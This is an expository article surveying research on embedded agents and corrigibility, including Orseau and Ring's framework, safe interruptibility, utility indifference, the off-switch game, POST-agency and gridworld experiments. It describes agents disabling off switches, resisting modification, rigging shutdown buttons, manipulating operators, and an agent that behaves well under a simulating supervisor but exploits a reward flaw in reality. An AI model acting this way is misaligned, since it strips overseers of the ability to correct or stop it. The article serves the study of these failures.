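Here $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the subset at most $\tilde l$ bits long. The sequence $\pi_{<t}$ ends at step $t-1$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ ends at step $t$. The probability $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ now covers the agent's computation as well as everything else in the environment. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The best agent, $\pi^*$, is the initial program of permitted length that leads to the best future on average.

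Without the length limit $\tilde l$, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are ready to use. The limit applies only at the start. Afterwards, the agent can grow as far as the environment allows. The definition needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent may also be able to improve the hardware it runs on, which AIXI can neither predict nor control.

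The change can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose an agent scores 1 point for each step it survives, up to 100 steps, and a falling rock has a 50% chance of crushing it at step 20 unless it moves. A careful program always finds a safe place but needs 30 steps of computing to do so. A crude program moves at once and escapes the rock 80% of the time.

If an outside device runs both programs instantly, the careful one is worth 100 and the crude one is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 19) = 91.9. If the environment runs them, the careful program is still computing when the rock lands, so it is worth only 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 19 = 59.5, and the crude program is the better agent.

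### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program sets the starting states of the cells in a square. If the program is limited to 10,000 bits, the square can be 100 by 100 cells. The cells outside it may start in any state.

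Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. Orseau and Ring think that if the square is large enough, such an agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

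It soon becomes hard to say which cells belong to the agent. In the Game of Life, an effect can spread by one cell per step in every direction. After 50 steps, the initial square may have affected a region of 200 by 200 cells, and cells outside the square may have affected every cell inside it. The heart may also have drifted from its starting position. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating the later $\pi_t$ as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function takes into account. If utility is the number of live cells in the grid, the window covers the whole grid, although the designers still set only the initial square.

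The agent does not have to contain its utility function either. The survival agent of 2011 had its utility function in its code and used it to compare actions. In the cellular automaton, the designers use the utility function to compare initial squares, and the best one might be just a heart surrounded by patterns that absorb gliders. Such a square would hold no description of the heart and no estimate of the danger. It would have no utility function for an intruder to corrupt, but an unusual glider might still destroy the heart. Another square might contain a program that pursues its own explicit goal and protects the heart only as a side effect.

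The environment computes even the agent's choices from the initial bits. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write $\pi_1$ exercise genuine choice, but add that these programmers are also part of the environment.

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes a search of this kind for patterns that can move and survive among obstacles in Lenia, a family of continuous cellular automata. Moving patterns found by hand often died when they hit obstacles. Unlike Orseau and Ring's designers, the researchers adjusted the automaton's rule as well as the initial pattern, so they partly chose the physics in which the agent had to survive.

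### When does an embedded agent die?

What is left of the agent depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose an agent copies its heart and its control program to a distant part of the grid at step 10. At step 20, gliders destroy both originals. At step 30, another glider destroys the copied control program but leaves the copied heart intact.

| What counts as the agent | When it dies |
|---|---|
| Its exact initial contents | As soon as any cell changes |
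| The original heart | Step 20 |
| Any working copy of the control program | Step 30 |
| Any copy of the heart | It is still alive |

Any row could serve as the utility function, and the definition would then determine which initial square is best, but not which row is right. Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or its horizon weights, and they leave the question open. They claim only that such questions can be discussed formally in their framework, whereas the traditional framework assumes that an agent exists from the first step.

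In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau responded to the worry that the framework loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He pointed out that a stone also fits the traditional description of an agent, as a system that ignores its inputs and always produces the same output. He also asked how anyone could identify an artificial general intelligence as a single entity if it had copied and split itself across many computers and robots.

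### What the definition leaves out

The definition ranks initial programs but doesn't specify how any of them should reason. It also takes $\rho$ as given, although $\rho$ has to predict what the environment will do with every possible program. Orseau and Ring concede that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls the framework elegant because it can express any way of embedding an agent, but he does not think it can be the basis of a solution because it provides no way to calculate $\rho$. He proposes an agent that learns an approximate model of itself from its history and uses that model to evaluate actions that would protect or improve the agent.

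Soares similarly objects that people who use the definition must supply a $\rho$ that already expresses their beliefs about the world, so the definition explains little about how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. The usual method doesn't work for an agent inside the world. Suppose a predictor considers every world that needs at most $t$ steps of computing between observations. Simulating them all takes the predictor more than $t$ steps, so any world that contains it also needs more than $t$, and the predictor assigns every such world zero probability.

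An embedded agent also has to consider what would happen if it acted differently. In a deterministic world that includes a deterministic agent, only one action can occur, and Soares says researchers do not yet understand well what the alternatives mean. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) considers a robot in a cellular automaton. The robot simulates its world twice, replacing the output of its decision-making part with 0 and then with 1. This requires first identifying which cells carry that output, which may be difficult once the agent's boundary has blurred.

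Orseau and Ring avoid this question by comparing initial programs, each with a well-defined future under $\rho$. This also avoids the problem of self-reference, which arises because an embedded agent changes the world by calculating, so any calculation of its own effects has to include itself. Their definition assigns each program the value it would get in the environment, and the best program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so is useful.

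Orseau replies that the difficulty comes from the real world. That is a fair defence of the definition as a statement of the problem, but anyone who uses the definition to choose a program still has to evaluate the candidates with limited resources.

### Trusting a successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) argues that an agent designing its own next version has the same task as the programmers who chose $\pi_1$. AIXI assumes that its future self will choose well, but an embedded agent has to convince itself of this.

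In their model, the agent makes one observation and takes one action, which also sets its next internal state. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which it does not fully trust. The suggester can propose another action, along with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

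Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The successor will act on whatever its own suggester proves, so the agent needs to know that anything the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, that system has to prove that whatever it proves is true. In particular, it has to prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

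The designers could add an axiom that the successor can be trusted, but the system could then prove anything, including that the fallback is the worst possible policy. If they leave the axiom out, the agent cannot approve even obviously safe changes. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, and Fallenstein and Soares show that it affects the Gödel machine too.

Fallenstein and Soares also use an informal example to show the danger of an agent trusting its later versions too much. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave everything as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons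 in the same way, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox.

This agent would not rank highly under Orseau and Ring's definition. Because the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1, very late steps count for almost nothing, so pressing the button extremely late is worth hardly more than never pressing it. This discounting penalizes waiting, but it does not remove the inconsistency, which comes from the axiom of trust rather than the goal.

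As a partial solution, each version of the agent can use a weaker proof system than the one before. An agent that starts at level seven can trust a successor at level six, but it runs out of levels after seven rewrites. A more promising approach uses an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next is sound for a limited class of statements. In a computable environment, these statements include the claim that an AI system never destroys the world. Fallenstein and Soares express discounted utility in a suitable form, so an agent of this kind can justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

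They still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem. They also admit that an agent can't realistically reason about its environment by formal logic. However, a system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox, so the difficulty is not limited to proofs.

### Later models of embedded agents

Reflective oracles, on which reflective AIXI relies, handle another kind of self-reference by allowing random answers. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so neither fixed answer can be right. Under the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the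 time, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answer is allowed. The oracle also redistributes any probability lost because a program never halts, so no missing probability remains that could represent death.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a related oracle for agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. These agents' hypotheses are whole universes, including some that contain agents like themselves. An agent can then treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two copies of an agent might play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate.

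Genewein and colleagues say this work addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself part of its environment, but the work explicitly leaves out the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. Its agents are still immortal in Orseau and Ring's sense, even though they are part of the world they predict.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study worlds like the Game of Life, where the environment can run any algorithm and each cell depends only on nearby cells. They describe an agent as a set of internal cells with input and output cells. They prove that such an agent has a formal boundary if, over some number of steps $k$, its internal cells depend only on themselves and the inputs. The agent then faces an environment in the traditional sense, which it can observe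 only in part.

This condition gives one answer to where an agent's boundary lies, but it does not determine when the agent dies. In the Game of Life, the inputs would have to include every outside cell that can affect the interior within $k$ steps. A glider that destroys the heart has to pass through those cells, so it counts as an observation, and the wreckage counts as the agent's new internal state.

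An embedded agent also has less capacity than its world. Ten cells with two states each have only 1,024 configurations, so with constant input the agent must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. Lewandowski and colleagues ask what such an agent can do with limited capacity, and propose an objective called interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

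Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, either from nothing or given its past inputs and outputs. Interactivity is high when the future is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach. They also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could on a practical version of interactivity based on prediction errors.

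They tested this version on neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear function did not sustain their interactivity. Deep linear networks did, and those with more layers reached higher levels.

The paper does not examine whether an agent with this objective would protect itself. The agent would have a reason to do so if damage left it with simple behaviour, because interactivity cannot be much higher than the complexity of the future. But if the damaged cells then behaved in complex ways that were predictable from their past, the objective would give the agent no reason to prevent the damage.

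## Can an agent be made indifferent to being stopped or changed?

People sometimes have good reasons to stop or alter a program, for example to repair a fault or correct a badly specified goal. An agent that judges changes by its present utility function will oppose any correction that lowers its expected utility, even if it knows its designers meant to give it a different goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. A corrigible agent would also avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety devices, and make sure that any agents it builds are corrigible too.

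### Overriding the agent's actions

A learning agent may come to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Another robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

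Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. A function $I(h)$ determines whether the history $h$ calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a stop signal. A second policy, $\pi^{INT}$, determines what the agent does in the meantime, such as standing still. The agent then behaves according to a mixture:

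$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that it obeys a call for interruption at step $t$. The agent must sometimes ignore the call, because constant interruptions could keep it from ever exploring parts of its world, but $\theta_t$ must approach 1 over time.

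Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions do not distort what the agent learns. To test this, Orseau and Armstrong take the history that the interrupted agent produces. From each point in it, they compare the value of the agent's own policy with the best possible value, assuming no further interruptions. The strong version requires this difference to tend to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does.

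Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, passes the strong test, while a similar algorithm called Sarsa fails even the weak one. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ for the value of action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, each algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

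The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. During an interruption, this is the forced action.

In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the agent starts in a state with two actions. The cautious action gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in the same state. The bold action gives 1 and leads to a second state, where the agent can earn 1 again, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the bold action is better, because an endless series of 1s is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

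Suppose both tables already contain the correct values, and operators then start interrupting the agent half the time in the second state. The forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning's target for the bold action doesn't depend on the forced action, so it stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa's target for the bold action falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when the agent is interrupted, so it averages 1.75. The cautious action has a higher target, 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the Sarsa agent learns to avoid the state where operators can interrupt it.

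A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: it calculates its target from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced action. The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether designers can adapt every learning algorithm so easily. When several agents learn together, interrupting one also changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this case.

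AIXI is a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it may stop exploring. Orseau and Armstrong instead adapt an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter, which follows the best policy for the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. They prove that it is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment if

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{1}{\log(t+1)}$$

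The probability that the agent obeys a call for interruption approaches 1 very slowly. After 1,000 steps, the agent still ignores about 14% of calls, and after a million steps about 7%. Reducing this to 1% takes more than $10^{43}$ steps. With Q-learning, one permitted schedule reduces it to 1% after 10,000 visits to a state.

These results depend on the agent planning as if nobody will override its choices. Q-learning makes this assumption by taking a maximum in its target, and AIXI makes it by taking a maximum in its recursion. Sarsa does not, because it learns from the action actually taken next. The same assumption therefore prevents AIXI from recognizing threats to its code and keeps Q-learning from learning to avoid the operator.

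Indifference also keeps the agent from preparing for an interruption. If operators stop a robot at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to leave its work in good order first. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution.

### Compensating the agent

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagines a person guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator. The system has a motive to seize the detonator unless it values being blown up as highly as carrying on. Armstrong proposes adjusting the system's utility function to make the two values equal. Its designers could do this without understanding the rest of the function. Soares and colleagues studied the same idea using a shutdown button.

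Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to normal operation and 2 to shutdown, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling the button guarantees normal operation, so the agent will give up as much as 4 units of utility to do so. If the designers add 8 to the utility of shutdown, both outcomes have a utility of 10 and the agent no longer has a reason to disable the button.

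| Added to shutdown | Value of shutdown | Value of leaving the button alone | Most the agent would pay to disable the button | Most it would pay to make sure someone presses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

An agent with too much compensation might misbehave to get people to press the button, like the agents that seek death under negative rewards. A fixed amount of compensation would also soon be wrong. If the agent's prospects improved until normal operation was worth 30, a compensated shutdown would still be worth only 10, and the agent would again give up as much as 10 in value to disable the button.

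Soares and colleagues therefore make the compensation depend on the agent's situation. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal operation, $U_S$ a utility function that favours shutting down, and $a$ the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The combined utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if someone presses} \end{cases}$$

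$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

This agent provably shuts down when someone presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and believes that nobody will press it. Q-learning is safely interruptible because it disregards the operator in the same way.

Because of this disregard, the agent has no motive to keep the button working. If a wire breaks, the agent leaves it broken, because repairing it would lower the value of both outcomes from 10 to 9.99.

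The same fault affects anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the control software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose a feature that stops the machines when someone presses the button lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.99, while omitting it lowers the value of a shutdown from 2 to −1,000. If the agent includes the feature, compensation of 7.99 raises the value of a shutdown to 9.99. If it omits the feature, the compensation rises to 1,010, which brings the value of a shutdown to 10. The agent omits the feature to gain 0.01, because the compensation always cancels the damage.

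The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, normal operation is worth 5 on average. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so normal operation is worth 10. Compensation raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It would also have a reason to remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. If its operators tended to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have a motive to change the operators.

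Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about alternatives might fix this second problem, but they consider the agent's neglect of its shutdown mechanisms harder to fix. A later version of Armstrong's method avoids the neglect, but the agent still acts on false beliefs and may take bad gambles. Designers also can't just tell the agent to preserve the button above all else, because it might then use all its resources to repeatedly check that it could shut down. Armstrong warned that designers would need great care to preserve indifference in an agent that rewrites itself.

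### Giving the agent a reason to defer

An agent has a positive reason to keep its off switch if it treats a person's decision to use the switch as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

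Suppose the robot sees a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person knows the true value and chooses rationally, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot would give up as much as 4 in value to keep the switch working. Deferring to such a person is never worse than acting at once, and it is strictly better if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

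The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, and at 100% they are equal. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring, so it will bypass a person who might stop a good action by mistake.

For a person who chooses wrongly with probability $e$, whichever outcome is true, deferring is worth $10(p - e)$ to a robot with confidence $p$, while acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$. If $p$ is at least one half, the robot prefers to defer only when

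$$e < 1 - p$$

The right-hand side is the robot's own chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make. At 60% confidence, it tolerates an error rate of up to 40%, but at 99% confidence it tolerates less than 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

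They also derive a general formula for the advantage $\Delta$ of deferring when the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot act, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices respond strongly to the true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. A random switch would give the robot no information, so deferring to it could never be better than the robot's own best choice.

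Later work confirms that the robot's uncertainty and the person's competence both matter. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to people who sometimes act irrationally. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the robot a message about their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

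Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about $U$ another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. Even without this option, obedience can reduce the robot's value to people. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that infers the underlying preferences of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better than one that follows instructions literally.

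Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection in 2015. If designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The agent is uncertain about how to satisfy people but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. This mistake cannot arise in the off-switch game, because the robot's goal there really is the person's good.

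### No preference between long and short runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to make agents accept shutdown even if their designers fail to give them the right goals. He would train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST. Such an agent that makes paperclips prefers ten paperclips to five in a one-day run, but has no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run.

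Thornley's agent therefore has incomplete preferences. Lacking a preference differs from ordinary indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will choose either one once that option improves slightly. Thornley's agent still has no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run after one of them improves. When it lacks a preference, it chooses at random.

Thornley argues that this would not make the agent choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. In his view, real choices only change the probabilities of different lengths, because a competent agent would not treat any length as impossible. If it did, it could never learn otherwise. He argues that a competent agent also would not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Similarly, someone who likes all the flavours in an ice-cream shop equally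 would not bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one at random.

Thornley proves from these conditions that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely. In his example, an agent that resists shutdown makes one fewer paperclip at first but is much more likely to get a second productive step.

| Choice | Paperclips if the run lasts one step | Paperclips if the run lasts two steps | Average number of paperclips |
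|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects to make 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. The neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. For either length, allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip, so the neutral agent allows it.

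The proof covers only cases where resistance has a drawback and brings no benefit at any given run length. Thornley thinks nearly all cases are like this, but he discusses exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because that is the best place for it. Or it might take successful resistance as evidence of its power, and so expect ten paperclips instead of two in the longer run. Neutrality then doesn't settle whether the agent will resist, because resisting is better at one length and worse at the other. Thornley expects any resistance in such cases to be feeble, since surviving after a token effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the token effort raises the chance of a longer run from 10% to only 10.01%.

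The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that exact copies would be neutral too, that producing capable agents without this neutrality would be difficult, and that people would notice it more easily.

A useful agent also has to make investments that pay off later. Thornley therefore adds conditions that make the agent sum its expected utilities for each possible length, ignoring how probable the lengths are. Suppose one action earns \$1 immediately, and another earns nothing at the first step and \$3 at the second. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would still invest if it had a 99% chance of being shut down after the first step, when investing would earn only 3 cents on average. Designers can change how much each length counts, but the agent still won't adjust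 its plans as shutdown becomes more or less likely.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that falls when they repeatedly choose runs of the same length. Small game-playing agents and language models both learned to vary the length of their runs while still pursuing their goals effectively at each length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this neutrality can make an agent give up large rewards. In one example, an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the game and collect two. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the agent would still choose the short one half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent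 only with the best result for each length.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, it is better not to have paid. The tax-dodger overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection with the example of a driver who is asked for \$10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not someone smashes the windshield, the driver would rather not have paid. But paying makes damage less likely, and the driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but its owner may still want the other 49.5 coins.

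Thorstad also doubts that the drawback is unavoidable. Thornley had earlier proved that, under certain conditions, an agent prevents people from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers the result it expects if nobody presses it. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what the agent learns from a request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might take an urgent request as evidence of danger, or prefer to comply. He considers the off-switch game a standard solution of this kind, but notes that Sven Neth has challenged it. The disagreement is largely about whether training will make agents care enough about people's wishes, since Thornley designed his proposal for cases where it does not.

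Thornley's proposal covers shutdown but not modification. If engineers reprogram a paperclip-making agent to make staples, its run may last just as long. The agent may therefore compare two runs of equal length, one with many paperclips and one with few, and use resources to prevent the change. To avoid this, the engineers would have to shut it down before altering it.

### Authorised change and sabotage

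An owner and an intruder may press the same button or make the same change to an agent's code. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to be interruptible only in ways its designers have specified, for example with a digitally signed message. The function $I$ checks the signature, but the learning algorithm ignores every interruption, whoever caused it. The agent therefore has no reason to protect the signing key from a thief. If the environment can write the agent's code, an intruder could also rewrite the check.

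Designers could similarly offer compensation only for a signed shutdown. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, being destroyed by a saboteur is worth 2, and the chance of sabotage is 50%. Without a signed shutdown, the agent expects 6. If it can arrange for the official button to be pressed whenever the saboteur is about to succeed, the button will stay unpressed only when there is no sabotage, and the agent expects 10. It therefore has a motive to turn sabotage into a signed shutdown, for the same reason that it built an arm to press the button on tails.

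Thornley's agent gives up nothing to prolong its run, whether its owner or a thief wants to end it. If someone tries to modify the agent without shortening the run, the agent judges the change by how it would affect paperclips, so it may resist its owner's correction as strongly as an intruder's tampering.

In the off-switch game, whether the robot defers depends on how reliably the person at the switch stops bad actions and permits good ones, not on whether that person has authority over it. The robot has no reason to defer to a saboteur who always does the reverse. It would also overrule an owner who made too many mistakes, and it would defer to a well-informed stranger with no right to give it orders.

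If the robot can't tell people apart, an intruder can also make it stop deferring to its owner. Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10, so acting at once is worth 6. The owner makes 80% of the decisions at the switch and is wrong 5% of the time. An intruder makes the other 20% and is always wrong. The combined error rate is 24%, so deferring is worth only 5.6, and the robot bypasses the switch. Deferring to the owner alone would be worth 7.5. If the robot could recognise the intruder and act on its own judgement in those cases, its average would be 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2. A reliable way to check who is at the switch would therefore be worth 1.2 more to the robot than acting at once. But an intruder who could write to its memory might plant a record showing that the owner had passed the check.

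## How do built agents behave when they can be altered or shut down?

Small simulated worlds can present ordinary learning programs with the same problems that universal agents face. Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau, built a set of such worlds at DeepMind for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In the two relevant here, an agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps.

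### An off switch and a flask of whisky

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a world where the shortest path to the goal passes through a cell in which, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the run ends. A button away from the path turns the interruptions off. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, while the route via the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted run scores −100. The direct route therefore averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29 points, compared with 38 for the route via the button.

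An agent that maximises its points will press the button, but the designers want it to ignore the interruptions. Their measure of performance, which the agent never sees, counts only uninterrupted runs. In those runs, the direct route scores 4 points higher.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. This result depended on Rainbow recording the move the agent made rather than the one it chose. When the agent chose to go left, an interruption made it move up instead, which left it where it was. If Rainbow had recorded this as the result of moving left, it would have learned that moving left often fails.

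In the other world, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and some gold. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards 90% of the agent's moves are random. The agent loses a point with each step, so drinking lowers its score if the random moves add more than five steps. Rainbow drank the whisky, but when the researchers replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the flask.

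Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent will walk straight to the gold afterwards, so it counts the 5 points but not what the agent loses by being drunk. Sarsa learns from the moves the agent actually makes when drunk. The whisky is like a mild form of the simpleton, and Q-learning fails to account for the danger, just as the traditional recursion would.

Leike and colleagues attributed the results to the standard distinction between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn about the best possible behaviour, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about their own behaviour. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not account for the results. They tested two versions of Sarsa, both on-policy, along with Q-learning and an evolutionary method that compares whole policies by their total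 reward. To make learning easier, they used a smaller whisky world and biased the drunken moves away from the goal.

| Algorithm | What it assumes about the next action | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that really occurs | Yes | No |
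| Evolution strategies | Nothing, as it looks only at total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds. An algorithm that takes changes to its actions into account avoids the whisky and disables the switch, and one that ignores them does neither. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the behavior they want in both worlds if they choose how the agent records each kind of change. If Q-learning records the move it chose instead of the drunken move that followed, the agent treats the whisky's effect as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the whisky. But the designers then have to decide in advance which changes the agent should take into account.

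In a third environment, a supervisor first simulates the agent and stops the real run if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept stopping them. The evolutionary method learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the lower-scoring algorithms arguably preferable, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

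These experiments confirm the mathematics for simple learners. But every run started afresh, so the agents could learn from thousands of shutdowns, which a mortal agent could not do.

### An AIXI that can reach its own parts

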